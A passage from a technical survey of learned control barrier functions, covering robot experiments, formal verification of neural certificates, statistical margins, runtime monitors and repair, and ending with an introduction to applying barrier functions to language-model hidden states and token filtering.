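Experiments with real robots show most clearly that a certificate can fail without the system failing. In *VertexCBF* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately stepped into the path of a wheeled robot that used a learned CBF. The robot avoided a collision in all ten trials, but the CBF's value sometimes became slightly negative, which means the robot had left its certified set.

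The filter still had permitted inputs when the violations occurred. The network had learned the CBF for an ideal vehicle, but the real one had slipping tyres, motors that the model did not describe, and noisy, delayed measurements of the pedestrians. Even a perfect proof for the ideal vehicle would not have prevented the violations.

*ORN-CBF* (2025) tested five methods on a ground robot, each in ten random obstacle arrangements. Two learned filters succeeded in all ten runs, and the other three methods succeeded in two, four and seven. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which covers the same two filters, shows that their values also dipped below zero. The designers had enlarged the obstacles by a margin, so the edge of the certified set was not at the real obstacle's surface and no collision followed.

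If a method has no collisions in ten runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a method that succeeded every time from one that succeeded only twice, but not from one that would fail once in twenty runs.

Staying inside the certified set can also interfere with the task, because a vehicle that stops in front of an obstacle and never moves again still satisfies its certificate. The racing filter of Vamsi and colleagues did not lower the success rate in simulation, but they list deadlock in front of obstacles as an open problem, along with the transfer to a real car.

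## Proving that a learned certificate holds along its whole boundary

A program that proves a learned certificate must check infinitely many states with finitely many calculations. This is possible because, in continuous time, only the states where h = 0 matter for invariance, and because a neural network is linear, or nearly linear, over a small enough region.

### What the proof has to establish

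A continuous trajectory can leave the safe set only through h = 0, so Nagumo's condition has to hold only there, however fast h decreases farther inside. The region to check therefore has one dimension fewer than the state space. With six state variables and 100 cells per variable, a full grid has 10¹² cells, but a smooth boundary passes through only about 10¹⁰ of them. In discrete time, checking only the boundary is not enough, because a state can jump across it in a single step.

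A complete proof has to show that:

- no unsafe state has h ≥ 0 (containment);
- at every state with h = 0, some admissible input gives ḣ ≥ 0 (invariance);
- invariance also holds, in a suitable form, at kinks, where h has no gradient, and the gradient is not zero anywhere else on the boundary.

*SEEV*, by Zhang and colleagues, verifies that the region h ≥ 0 contains no unsafe states without searching its whole interior. It assumes that the unsafe region is connected, so a path within that region joins any two unsafe states. If one has h < 0 and the other has h ≥ 0, the path must cross the boundary h = 0. So if one unsafe state has h < 0 and the boundary contains no unsafe state, the whole unsafe region has h < 0. With several obstacles, the program repeats the test for each.

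A proof on the boundary does not ensure that a particular safety filter will work inside the safe set. For example, if h = 1 − x and ẋ = 10(1 − x), the state approaches the edge at x = 1 but never crosses it, and ḣ = 0 at the edge, so the boundary test succeeds. But ḣ = −10h inside, which violates a filter's requirement that ḣ ≥ −h at every interior state. Some methods therefore prove the CBF inequality, with a fixed γ, at every state with h ≥ 0.

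Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, check the barrier condition at all states that satisfy the constraints, including those where h is negative. They do not check separately for zero gradients, which they expect almost never to occur in tanh networks. This omission is less serious because they check both sides of the boundary. For example, the earlier counterexample, h = −x³ with ẋ = 1, meets the condition at x = 0, where the gradient is zero, but violates it just outside the safe set.

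### Exact checking, piece by piece

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give a small example that one can work through by hand. The system is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with an unlimited input u, and the unsafe states are those more than 3 units from the origin. The candidate is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. A ReLU network with four hidden neurons computes it exactly, by subtracting max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂) from 1. The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond with its tips one unit from the origin, so containment holds.

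**Listing the pieces.** The activation pattern, which is the set of neurons that are switched on, determines which linear formula the network computes. Here four patterns meet the boundary, one for each side of the diamond. A larger network has far too many patterns to try them all, so the program divides the state space into cells, bounds h on each, and keeps the cells where h might be zero. It then finds which neurons can switch in those cells. For each remaining pattern, it solves a linear program to check whether any state with that pattern has h = 0.

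**Testing each piece.** On the upper right side, h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, so

ḣ = −(x₁ + u) − (−x₁ + 5x₂) = −u − 5x₂,

and any u ≤ −5x₂ will do. On the upper left side, h = 1 + x₁ − x₂, so ḣ = u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, and any u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁ will do. The two lower sides are mirror images. All four pieces pass.

At a kink, the state must be able to move into the region of at least one adjoining piece without lowering that piece's h. At the top of the diamond, (0, 1), the velocity is (u, 5). Moving into the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, but keeping h from falling there requires u ≤ −5. Moving into the left-hand region requires u ≤ 0, but keeping h from falling there requires u ≥ 5. No input meets both conditions on either side, so the certificate is false. The right-hand tip, (1, 0), passes the test with any u ≤ −2.

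The defect affects every point in the diamond where x₂ exceeds 0.2, because x₂ grows there whatever the input. A state that starts at (0, 0.5) leaves the diamond within 0.2 units of time.

In a system without an input, a violation at a kink also shows up on a neighbouring piece, but in a system with an input, two neighbouring pieces can each pass even if no input is permitted on both. A program that did not check the kinks would have certified the diamond. If the input were limited to values between −4 and 4, the upper right side would also fail wherever x₂ > 0.8.

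For larger networks, testing each piece means solving an optimisation problem to search for a state where no admissible input works. Zhang and colleagues verified a network with 1,024 neurons in one hidden layer in 108 seconds, for a system with two state variables. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, took about a second for 32 neurons but returned no answer after three hours for 64. The number of state variables mattered most. For a spacecraft with six state variables, verifying a network with three layers of 32 neurons required checking 207,405 patterns and took 3.9 hours.

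The method looks for any admissible input rather than assuming a particular controller, which prevents some false alarms. In a task where an aircraft avoids a tree, dReal rejected a network because the given controller made h fall at a rate of 1.30 at a state near the boundary. With no steering input, h would have risen slightly there. The exact method accepted the network, and a filter can correct the controller at such states.

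### Fewer pieces and cheaper tests

In the exact method, listing the pieces usually takes much longer than testing them. For one obstacle-avoidance network, the listing took 11,730 of the 11,749 seconds. SEEV instead finds the pieces by walking along the boundary. It searches the line between a safe and an unsafe sample for a first piece that contains a point where h = 0, then switches one neuron at a time to find the neighbouring pieces, and repeats this from each neighbour. The walk covers only the part of the boundary connected to the first piece, so each disconnected part needs its own walk.

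SEEV also runs easy tests before hard ones. A kink passes without optimisation if h rises with zero input on all the pieces that meet there, or if the input is unlimited and pushes h in the same direction on all of them. For an eight-variable system and a network with four layers of 16 neurons, the check took 22.4 seconds, while the 2023 method did not finish in three hours.

Training can also reduce the computation needed for the check. SEEV adds a loss term that penalises differences between the activation patterns of nearby boundary states. In the spacecraft task, a strong version of this term reduced the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 for a network with four layers of eight neurons, and the certified set stayed the same size. For one obstacle-avoidance network, the certified set shrank by about 6 per cent.

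### Enclosing the network over boxes

A tanh network has no flat pieces, so a program cannot list them. Bound propagation handles such networks by dividing the state space into boxes and enclosing the network's value and slope on each one:

1. It replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one above and one below its curve. For a ReLU neuron whose input y lies between −1 and 3, the output lies above 0 and below 0.75(y + 1). Combining these lines layer by layer gives bounds on h.
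2. It bounds the slope of h in the same way, using the chain rule.
3. It multiplies the slope bounds by bounds on the system's velocity, which gives bounds on ḣ.
4. If h is certainly negative, invariance needs no test there, and the box contains no certified state. If the required inequality certainly holds, the program has proved the box. If neither is certain, it splits the box and starts again.

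The box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6 contains part of the diamond's upper right side. The slope of h is (−1, −1) throughout the box. Without the input, ẋ₁ is at most 0.6 and ẋ₂ is at most −0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 2.6, so h falls at a rate of at most 3.2. If the input can reach at most 3.15 in either direction, it can offset 3.15 of this. That leaves a lower bound of −0.05 on ḣ, so the box is undecided.

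The true minimum is 0.15. The bound is too low because it uses x₁ = 0.6 in one place and x₁ = 0.4 in another. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0.5 lowers the 3.2 to 3.1 in each half, and both halves pass.

Keeping x₁ as a symbol would have avoided the split, because x₁ cancels in the formula for ḣ. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ReLU networks. The method covers the boundary with boxes and carries bounds that are linear in the state through the product of slope and velocity. The paper reports a verified rate 20 per cent higher than that of interval-based methods, in less total time.

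Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend linear bounds to other activation functions, including tanh. The difficulty is that the slope of a network is a product of uncertain quantities. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and hence

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so the program can bound one product after another and keep every bound linear. It works on triangles, or simplices in higher dimensions, instead of boxes, and splits an undecided one in two by bisecting its longest edge. It also computes opposite bounds that can prove a violation. Most of the splitting happens where h or the expression tested in the inequality is close to zero.

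Vertovec and colleagues completely verified every network on six benchmarks with two to four state variables. Two of them took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The hardest took 36 minutes and about three million regions, on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed LightCROWN, a further refinement that derives tighter slope bounds from the exact properties of functions such as tanh.

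Splitting does not help at the kink of a ReLU network. In any box around the top of the diamond, however small, the slope in the x₁ direction ranges from −1 to 1, whereas for a tanh network the range of slopes shrinks with the box. The program can verify a kink only if one input works for every slope in the range, as u = −2 does at the right-hand tip. At an inward-pointing corner, the state only needs to be able to enter one of the two pieces, so an exact test can pass where bounds are inconclusive.

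### Training with the checker in the loop

When a check fails, the program adds the counterexample to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the check. In SEEV, Zhang and colleagues tested this on two systems, with four network sizes and three random starts each. Within 50 passes through the data, 12 of the 24 runs produced a valid certificate. Without counterexamples, only one did.

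Wang, Knoedler and colleagues check the network after every 20 training passes and add the centre of each smallest box that is still undecided to the training data. Their bounds treat value, slope and velocity as independent, so some of these states may not violate any condition. Training on them still helps because it pushes the network to meet the conditions by a wider margin.

They tested the loop on a pendulum with two state variables and a tanh network with 36 neurons. After 200 training passes without the checker, the network still violated the CBF inequality in places. With the checker, the network was verified after 240 training passes, and a separate test at a million states found no violation. The whole process took 20 minutes. A loop that used a general constraint solver reached its limit of 100 rounds after 89 minutes without producing a valid certificate.

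*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* includes such bounds in the loss, and so trains on whole sets of states instead of points. In the square above, the bound of −0.05 would add 0.05 to the loss, and training would adjust the weights to remove it. The certificate is proved once all such contributions are zero, but training is not guaranteed to achieve this. Systems with polynomial or more complicated dynamics needed deeper networks than linear systems did.

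### Extracting a valid set from a false certificate

When a certificate is false, a smaller set inside it may still be valid. The easiest way to look for one is to raise the level, using h ≥ c instead of h ≥ 0 for some c > 0. Hu and colleagues point out that raising the level can always exclude all unsafe states. But invariance has to be proved again at the new level, because the CBF inequality still allows h to fall at a rate of up to γc when h = c. The program has to show that at each state where h = c, some input gives ḣ ≥ 0.

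No level works for the diamond, because the top of the smaller diamond is at (0, 1 − c), where x₂ still rises at the rate 5(1 − c).

A better cut comes from the dynamics. x₂ stops rising only if x₁ ≥ 5x₂, and x₁ is at most 1 − x₂ inside the diamond, so no state with x₂ > 1/6 can stay in the diamond. Consider the parallelogram with corners at (1, 0), (5/6, 1/6), (−1, 0) and (−5/6, −1/6). None of its sides is horizontal, so an unlimited input can push the state inwards along each one. At (1, 0), any u ≤ −12 keeps the state in the parallelogram. At (5/6, 1/6), u = −5/6 holds the state still. The other two corners follow by symmetry. The parallelogram is therefore a valid certified set, with a sixth of the diamond's area.

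Without such insight, a program can divide the false set into cells and delete every cell from which no input keeps the state in the remaining cells. Each deletion creates a new edge, so the program has to repeat this until there are no more cells to delete. The remaining set is invariant if the calculation covers all states in each cell, but it may be empty, and the number of cells again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

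### Certification through monotonicity

If the states have a natural order, a few calculations can replace checks on many boxes. For the car braking before a wall, one state is at least as dangerous as another if the car is no farther from the wall and no slower. If two cars start in states ordered this way and both brake fully for a second, the order stays the same. A program therefore has to test only the most dangerous states in a set.

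Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² in steps of one second. The certified set has three corner states: 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, and standing still at the wall. It contains these corners and every state less dangerous than at least one of them. One second of braking takes the car from the first corner exactly to the second, and another second takes it to the third, where it stays. These three calculations prove that the car can stay in the set from any of its infinitely many states. Because the distance only shrinks during a step, the car cannot hit the wall between steps either.

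The set requires more distance than the car needs, with 10 metres required at 6 m/s when 3.6 would be enough. With 21 corners and 0.1-second steps, the set requires 4.2 metres at 6.1 m/s, where the car needs 3.7.

The same argument works for a learned h that falls whenever danger rises, which a designer can ensure by fixing the signs of the network's weights. For each box that meets the boundary, the program tests only the most dangerous corner. If h is nonnegative one step later, the whole box passes. This test doesn't need a bound on the slope.

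The argument works only for a fixed controller that preserves the order, and many systems have no useful order. For example, if a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, being farther to the left is sometimes safer and sometimes more dangerous.

### How far the proofs reach

| Method | Conditions proved | Largest dimension and network | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check (2023) | Containment; invariance on the boundary, including kinks | 8 variables, 1 layer of 16 neurons; 6 variables, 3 layers of 32; 2 variables, 2 layers of 512 | 35 seconds; 3.9 hours; 10 minutes | All fully trained networks with 2, 3 and 6 variables |
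| SEEV (2024) | Same | 8 variables, 4 layers of 16 | 22 seconds | 12 of 24 training runs |
| Branch and bound in training (2023) | Containment; CBF inequality at all states that meet the constraints | 2 variables, 1 layer of 36 | 20 minutes, including training | Pendulum certified after 240 passes |
| Linear bounds (2025) | Containment; CBF inequality wherever h ≥ 0 | Up to 4 variables; layers of 128, 256 and 128 | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes | 6 of 6 benchmarks |

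The success figures measure different things. SEEV's figure counts attempts to train a valid certificate from scratch, whereas the exact check and the linear bounds started from networks that their designers had already trained. The times come from different computers and systems.

No system in the table has more than eight state variables, while the fighter jet for which So and colleagues trained a certificate has 16. Methods that split boxes scale poorly because halving every side of a box produces four boxes when there are two variables and 256 when there are eight. SEEV avoids the grid, but the number of pieces still rises steeply, and the SEEV paper describes higher dimensions as an open challenge.

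### What a completed proof still assumes

All the methods in the table assume that the equations of motion are known. Even a small error in those equations may invalidate a proof, as the parallelogram shows. At its corner (5/6, 1/6), exactly one input works. If the coefficient 5 in the system were actually 5.01, x₂ would rise there for every input, and the certificate would be false.

Moving that corner to (0.85, 0.15), and the opposite one to match, reduces the set's area by a tenth. Any input between about −2.08 and −0.75 then works at the corner. The set remains valid either for coefficients up to about 5.67 or for an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 on x₂. In general, a disturbance that changes the velocity by at most w can lower ḣ by at most ‖∇h‖w. Where h has a gradient, a proof that covers the disturbance must show that some input gives ḣ ≥ ‖∇h‖w instead of ḣ ≥ 0. The proof holds only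 while the real disturbance stays below w.

The mathematics also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits and cannot represent −5/6 exactly, so no real controller could apply the one input that the first parallelogram requires. Rounding errors can also make the bounds invalid unless the program always rounds them in the cautious direction. SEEV's guarantee relies on dReal, which works with a small numerical tolerance. Its result is reliable when it rules out a counterexample, but a counterexample that it reports may exist only within that tolerance. Requiring ḣ to exceed a small positive number protects against most of these errors.

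Even an exact proof covers only the unsafe states that someone specified. In the obstacle-avoidance benchmark, the tree is a disc of radius 0.2 and the aircraft is a point, so the proof does not cover the wings unless the designer enlarges the disc to allow for them. In the benchmark of a cart balancing a pole, Vertovec and colleagues define safety only by the cart's position. The program examines pole angles up to 30 degrees on either side, and nothing else limits the angle. If a certified set reaches the edge of that range, the state can leave the set there without violating any condition that the program checked. Robey and colleagues prevented this by treating a layer around the sampled region as unsafe.

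These proofs assume a controller that reacts continuously, but a digital controller holds its input constant between updates. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues say that how to close this gap is an open question.

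## Statistical margins, monitoring and repair during operation

Complete proofs for learned certificates have so far covered systems with up to eight state variables. For larger systems, an engineer can use the failures in simulated runs to set a margin. Once the system is in use, other methods can check or correct the certificate by comparing it with the system's observed behavior.

### Setting a margin from simulated failures

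Suppose a network Ṽ(x) approximates the safety value function, here the smallest distance to an obstacle along the best future trajectory. If the network were exact, every state with Ṽ > 0 would be safe. Conformal calibration allows for its errors by accepting only states with Ṽ > δ, where the threshold δ comes from test failures. For a target of at most 0.5 per cent unsafe states, at 99 per cent confidence, it could go as follows:

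1. Draw 1,000 states at random from those with Ṽ > 0.
2. Simulate the system from each of them, using the controller that always picks the input that raises Ṽ fastest. Suppose four runs end in a collision.
3. Look up Ṽ at the four starting states. Say the values are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.11 metres.
4. Raise δ to 0.11, so that no failure remains above it.

This δ is too low only if all 1,000 draws missed the worst 0.5 per cent of states, which are the unsafe states with the highest learned values. The probability of that is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent, which is within the permitted 1 per cent. If the target were 1 per cent of states instead of 0.5 per cent, two failures could remain above the threshold, and δ = 0.03 would be enough.

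The bound of 0.5 per cent applies to all states drawn in the first step. If 6 per cent of them are rejected because their values are 0.11 or less, the bound among the accepted states is 0.5/0.94, or 0.53 per cent. The margin is somewhat cautious because it treats every state that led to a collision as unsafe, even though a better controller might have avoided the collision. The same kind of calibration could supply the error bound required for error-to-state safety, but that bound would hold only with a stated probability.

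Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, set a much stricter target of at most 0.1 per cent unsafe states at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. Meeting this target would take 36,823 simulations even if none failed. For a model racing car with seven state variables, the correction was δ = 0.12, on a value that measures distance to the edge of the track. In the slice of the state space they plot, the corrected safe set is almost the same as the uncorrected one.

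For a drone that moves only up and down, Feng and colleagues could also compute the true safe set, which fills 26.22 per cent of the state space. The corrected set fills 24.62 per cent, so the learning errors and the correction together make it about 6 per cent smaller than the true set.

These losses are small because the networks were accurate. The table shows the corrected safe set, as a percentage of the state space, for three ways of training the network: on the equation that defines the exact value, on approximate values from simulated optimal control, and on both.

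| System | State variables | Equation only | Approximate values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus 1 parameter | 0 | 0 | 24.62 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 76.08 |
| Quadcopter | 13 | 71.26 | 42.99 | 93.69 |
| Publisher–subscriber benchmark | 40 | 38.21 | not tested | 97.14 |

A zero means that no threshold left a usable set. For the vertical drone, this happened with a network whose mean squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.009 for the network trained on both. The last phase of training also gave extra weight to unsafe states that the network classified as safe. The racing car's certified volume was 76.1 per cent with this phase and 66.5 per cent without it. The guarantee for the car covers only one second of driving because the learned value has a one-second horizon.

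### Guarantees from the training trajectories

Conformal calibration needs test runs that were not used in training. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) instead uses the training runs themselves to bound the share of new trajectories that violate the certificate's conditions. Its algorithm records which trajectories influenced the network. Training on those alone would give the same network, so the remaining trajectories can serve as tests. The fewer trajectories that influenced the network, the lower the bound. This kind of guarantee, which holds with high confidence and allows a small share of violations, is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

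For a jet-engine model with two state variables, Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories to obtain a violation bound of 1.5 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, after about six minutes of computation. An earlier method needed 257,149 samples and 85 minutes, but its guarantee, at the same confidence, covers every trajectory. With four state variables, the earlier method would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples. Rickard and colleagues used 100 trajectories, but their bound was a weak 21 per cent.

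A computer stores a trajectory only at separate times, and the certificate could fail between them. Rickard and colleagues therefore tighten the limit on the certificate's rate of change by

d = Δt·v·(b·L_f + v·L_g),

where Δt is the longest time between samples, v the highest speed of the state, b the steepest slope of the certificate, and L_f and L_g the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and of the certificate's gradient. With Δt = 0.01 seconds, v = 2, b = 1, L_f = 1 and L_g = 5, the margin is 0.22 per second.

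In this method, high certificate values mean danger, and the certificate may rise as long as it cannot reach an unsafe value before the time horizon ends. If the gap between starting and unsafe values is 1 and the horizon is 10 seconds, the certificate may rise by up to 0.1 per second. Subtracting a margin of 0.22 lowers this limit to −0.12, so the certificate must fall by at least 0.12 per second at every sampled step. Sampling ten times as often reduces the margin to 0.022, which allows a rise of up to 0.078 per second.

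### When the controller visits other states

Both guarantees are probabilities over a sampling distribution, but a controller in use may visit states in different proportions. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the accepted states are unsafe, and all of them lie in a layer at the edge that holds 2 per cent of the volume. Then one state in 20 within the layer is unsafe. A controller that spends half its time there is in an unsafe state 2.5 per cent of the time, which is 25 times the bound.

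More generally, if the controller visits every region at most K times as often as the sampling did, the bound grows by a factor of K. If the controller reaches states that the sampling never covered, there is no bound.

Operating at the edge of the constraints can improve performance. The fastest line through a bend touches the side of the track, and the optimal plan often reaches a limit. Some safety filters allow this by design, replacing the controller's input with a fallback only when the state reaches the edge of the safe set. This interferes least with the task, but Wang and colleagues warn that the input can switch rapidly between the controller's and the fallback if the controller keeps driving the system to the edge.

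Feng and colleagues tested their racing car with a controller that reliably drove it off the track, after 36 metres on average. With a filter based on the learned value, the car completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision. At 95 per cent confidence, the collision rate per run could still be as high as 9.5 per cent.

An engineer can recalibrate δ on states recorded while the controller and filter are in use. However, a new δ changes when the filter intervenes, and therefore which states the system visits next. Successive states in a run also depend on each other, whereas ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution.

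The following methods work during operation and do not need the states to follow the distribution used in training.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Delay | Before or after the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal filter | Observations, learned safety value, learned fallback controller | The task's action or the fallback action | Corrects its threshold one step after an error | Switches before a predicted crossing, but learns from errors afterwards |
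| Drift monitor | The certificate's value at each step | Alarm | Often dozens of steps | Usually before; can miss fast exits |
| Look-ahead check | Current state, model of the dynamics, input limits, certificate | Pass or warning | Under 16 milliseconds per step on average | Before |
| Local repair | Model, controller, old certificate, position of a new obstacle | New certificate, and if necessary a new controller, near the obstacle | 11 seconds to 15.5 minutes | Before, if the system can wait |

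### Adjusting the threshold during a run

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposes a filter for systems that see their surroundings through a camera. A network predicts the safety value that each possible action would lead to. After the next image arrives, the filter calculates what the prediction should have been and stores any overestimate. It then adds a margin q to the threshold, chosen so that only a share p_t of past overestimates exceed it. If the next action chosen for the task scores below the raised threshold, the filter uses a learned fallback controller instead.

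The share p_t changes after every step according to

p_{t+1} = p_t + λ(p − e_t),

where p is the error rate that the designer tolerates, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers p_t by 0.04 and each correct bound raises it by 0.01. After several errors in a row, p_t is so low that the margin becomes infinite and the filter always chooses the fallback.

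The update rule alone guarantees that the long-run error rate approaches p, whatever states the system visits. If p_t starts at 0.2, the error rate after T steps differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T. This allows up to 217 errors in 1,000 steps, all of which could occur at the constraint boundary. The filter also measures errors against the network's own value at the next state. If the network gives a high value to every state near an obstacle, these values match each other and the margin does not grow.

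In a simulated driving task, Huriot and colleagues counted how many of the roughly 600 steps in each run had a learned value below its limit. With random changes to the steering, the average fell from 4.8 steps with a fixed threshold to 1.7 with the adaptive one. With changes to both speed and steering, it fell only from 3.4 to 2.4.

In a harder navigation task of 1,000 steps, the count fell from 140 to 20 with p = 0.1. At that setting, the vehicle reached 0.8 goals per run, compared with 1.16 for the fixed threshold and 5.92 without a filter. The lower count shows that the filter follows the learned value more closely, but it does not measure real collisions. The vehicle is safer only to the extent that the learned value is correct.

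### Testing a certificate against observed steps

A certificate for a system with random disturbances can only bound the probability of failure. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. If B does not rise on average from any safe state, the probability of ever leaving the set is at most the value of B at the starting state. A learned B may not meet this condition.

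Their monitor tests the condition with a number M that starts at 1 and changes at each step by

M_{t+1} = M_t·(1 + b_t·ΔB),

where ΔB is the change in B. M is like the fortune of a gambler who bets that B will rise. The stake b_t depends only on earlier steps. It is larger when B has recently been rising and zero when B has been falling. If the certificate is valid, the bets are at best fair, and by a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. An alarm at M = 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per run, however long the run lasts.

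The stake must not exceed 1/B, or M could become negative, and this limits how fast evidence can build up. If B rises steadily from 0.1 to 1, M can grow at most tenfold, so a monitor with an alarm level of 20 does not raise an alarm even though the state goes straight to the edge. The monitor is more likely to raise an alarm when B starts lower or rises several times with falls in between.

With the false-alarm limit set at 5 per cent, the highest rate for two valid certificates was 0.9 per cent across 1,000 starting states. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for about 80 per cent of the starting states. In one of the systems with an invalid certificate, an added disturbance had made the certificate false, but no run left the safe set. An alarm is therefore evidence against the certificate, but it does not predict a crash.

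Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm controlled by a network that turns camera images and written instructions into commands. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force, and stopped the arm when the monitor raised an alarm. The share of faulty runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace fell from 46.1 to 10.6 per cent. When an alarm came before an exit, it came a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, earlier. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

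The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step and needed no model of the arm. To get early alarms, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm level at the start of each run, which raised the bound on false alarms to 27 per cent. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered a false alarm. With the usual constant level and a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent, 22.2 per cent of the faulty runs still left the workspace.

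### Checking only the region ahead

If the equations of motion are known, a program can prove the certificate's conditions for just the states the system could reach soon. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for ReLU networks. Its monitor uses the current state and the limits on the input to compute a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time. The monitor does not require a description of the controller.

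If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise it moves along the certificate's boundary from one flat piece to the next, as SEEV does, but checks only the pieces within the region. If a piece fails the check, a backup controller can take over.

The check must cover more time than the backup needs, because the system keeps moving during the calculation. If a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and the monitor measures its state every 0.1 seconds, the check must cover 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

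In a simulated satellite rendezvous with six state variables, the check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. Complete verification of a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons ran for two hours without an answer. The monitor gave warnings on 5 of 323 trajectories with a 4-second lookahead and on 164 with a 20-second lookahead. Many of the trajectories with warnings might never have reached the faulty piece, since the region accounts for every possible input, not just the one the controller will choose.

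The guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so the average time is not enough to establish it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the region meets more pieces, and warn that a backup controller may then act too late.

### Repairing part of a certificate

A certificate can become false because the surroundings change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an obstacle that appears after the system is in use. They draw a box around the obstacle and replace the certificate only inside the box. Extra conditions at the edge of the box ensure that the state can pass between the old certificate and the new one without losing the guarantee.

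The repair has three stages, and each starts only if the one before fails:

- **Changing the last layer.** The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. If only these weights change, the certificate's conditions at each point of a grid are linear inequalities, which a linear program can solve together. Margins based on Lipschitz constants cover the states between the grid points.
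- **Changing the controller too.** The algorithm adjusts the controller in the direction that reduces the remaining violations, then solves the linear program again.
- **Retraining inside the box.** Both networks are learned afresh, but only for this region.

On four benchmark systems, repair for the first obstacle took between 50 and 932 seconds. Repairs for later obstacles took 11 to 86 seconds in the cases reported in detail, since the algorithm could start from the previous repair. Retraining everything succeeded only for the first obstacle, and on only three of the systems. On those three, repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast as retraining, an average of 17.3. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than with the original controller.

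The size of the box affects both whether a solution exists and how long retraining takes. In a task where a car climbs a hill, the standard box took 11.9 seconds, while a box with 1.4 times the standard margin around the obstacle needed 402 seconds of retraining. A box with 0.6 times the standard margin left too little room for a solution.

All these times are far too long for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving vehicle. The method suits lasting changes, such as a rockfall in a mine that the same vehicles pass every day. In one benchmark with three new obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, and the success rate afterwards was 100 per cent. A shield, which checks every action and replaces unsafe ones, used 573 seconds of computation over 200 runs and succeeded in 97 per cent of them. But a shield can also respond to an obstacle that soon disappears.

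If the dynamics have changed, recorded runs can be used to estimate the change. For the faulty robot arm, Cao and colleagues fitted a linear relation between commands and actual movements to three recorded runs at a time, and used it to correct later commands. The share of runs that left the workspace fell to 0.6 per cent, and task completion rose from 7 to 56 per cent.

In another system, retraining both the controller and the certificate reduced exits from the safe set from 42.9 to 0.04 per cent of runs, and the monitor gave no more alarms. These results are strong evidence that the new controller is safer in the conditions tested, but they do not prove that the new certificate is valid, because an invalid certificate can also have a low alarm rate.

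## Learned barriers applied to the internal states of language models

A proof for a learned certificate starts from a written description of the unsafe states. Since 2024, researchers have also applied CBFs to large language models, where the state can have thousands of variables and nobody can write such a description.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The list has 1,536 numbers in the small model Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. A classifier can often predict from these numbers whether an answer is harmful. The methods in this section use the classifier's output as h, so the boundary of the safe set is where the classification changes from safe to harmful.

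### Filtering the text itself

The earliest of these methods uses the text rather than the hidden states. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) used a filter to make Llama 3 8B write only positive text. Their barrier function h is a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". Before the model adds a token, the filter computes h for the text with that token attached and removes the token unless h(new text) ≥ β·h(current text), which is the discrete-time CBF condition. With β = 0, the filter blocks only tokens that would make h less than zero.

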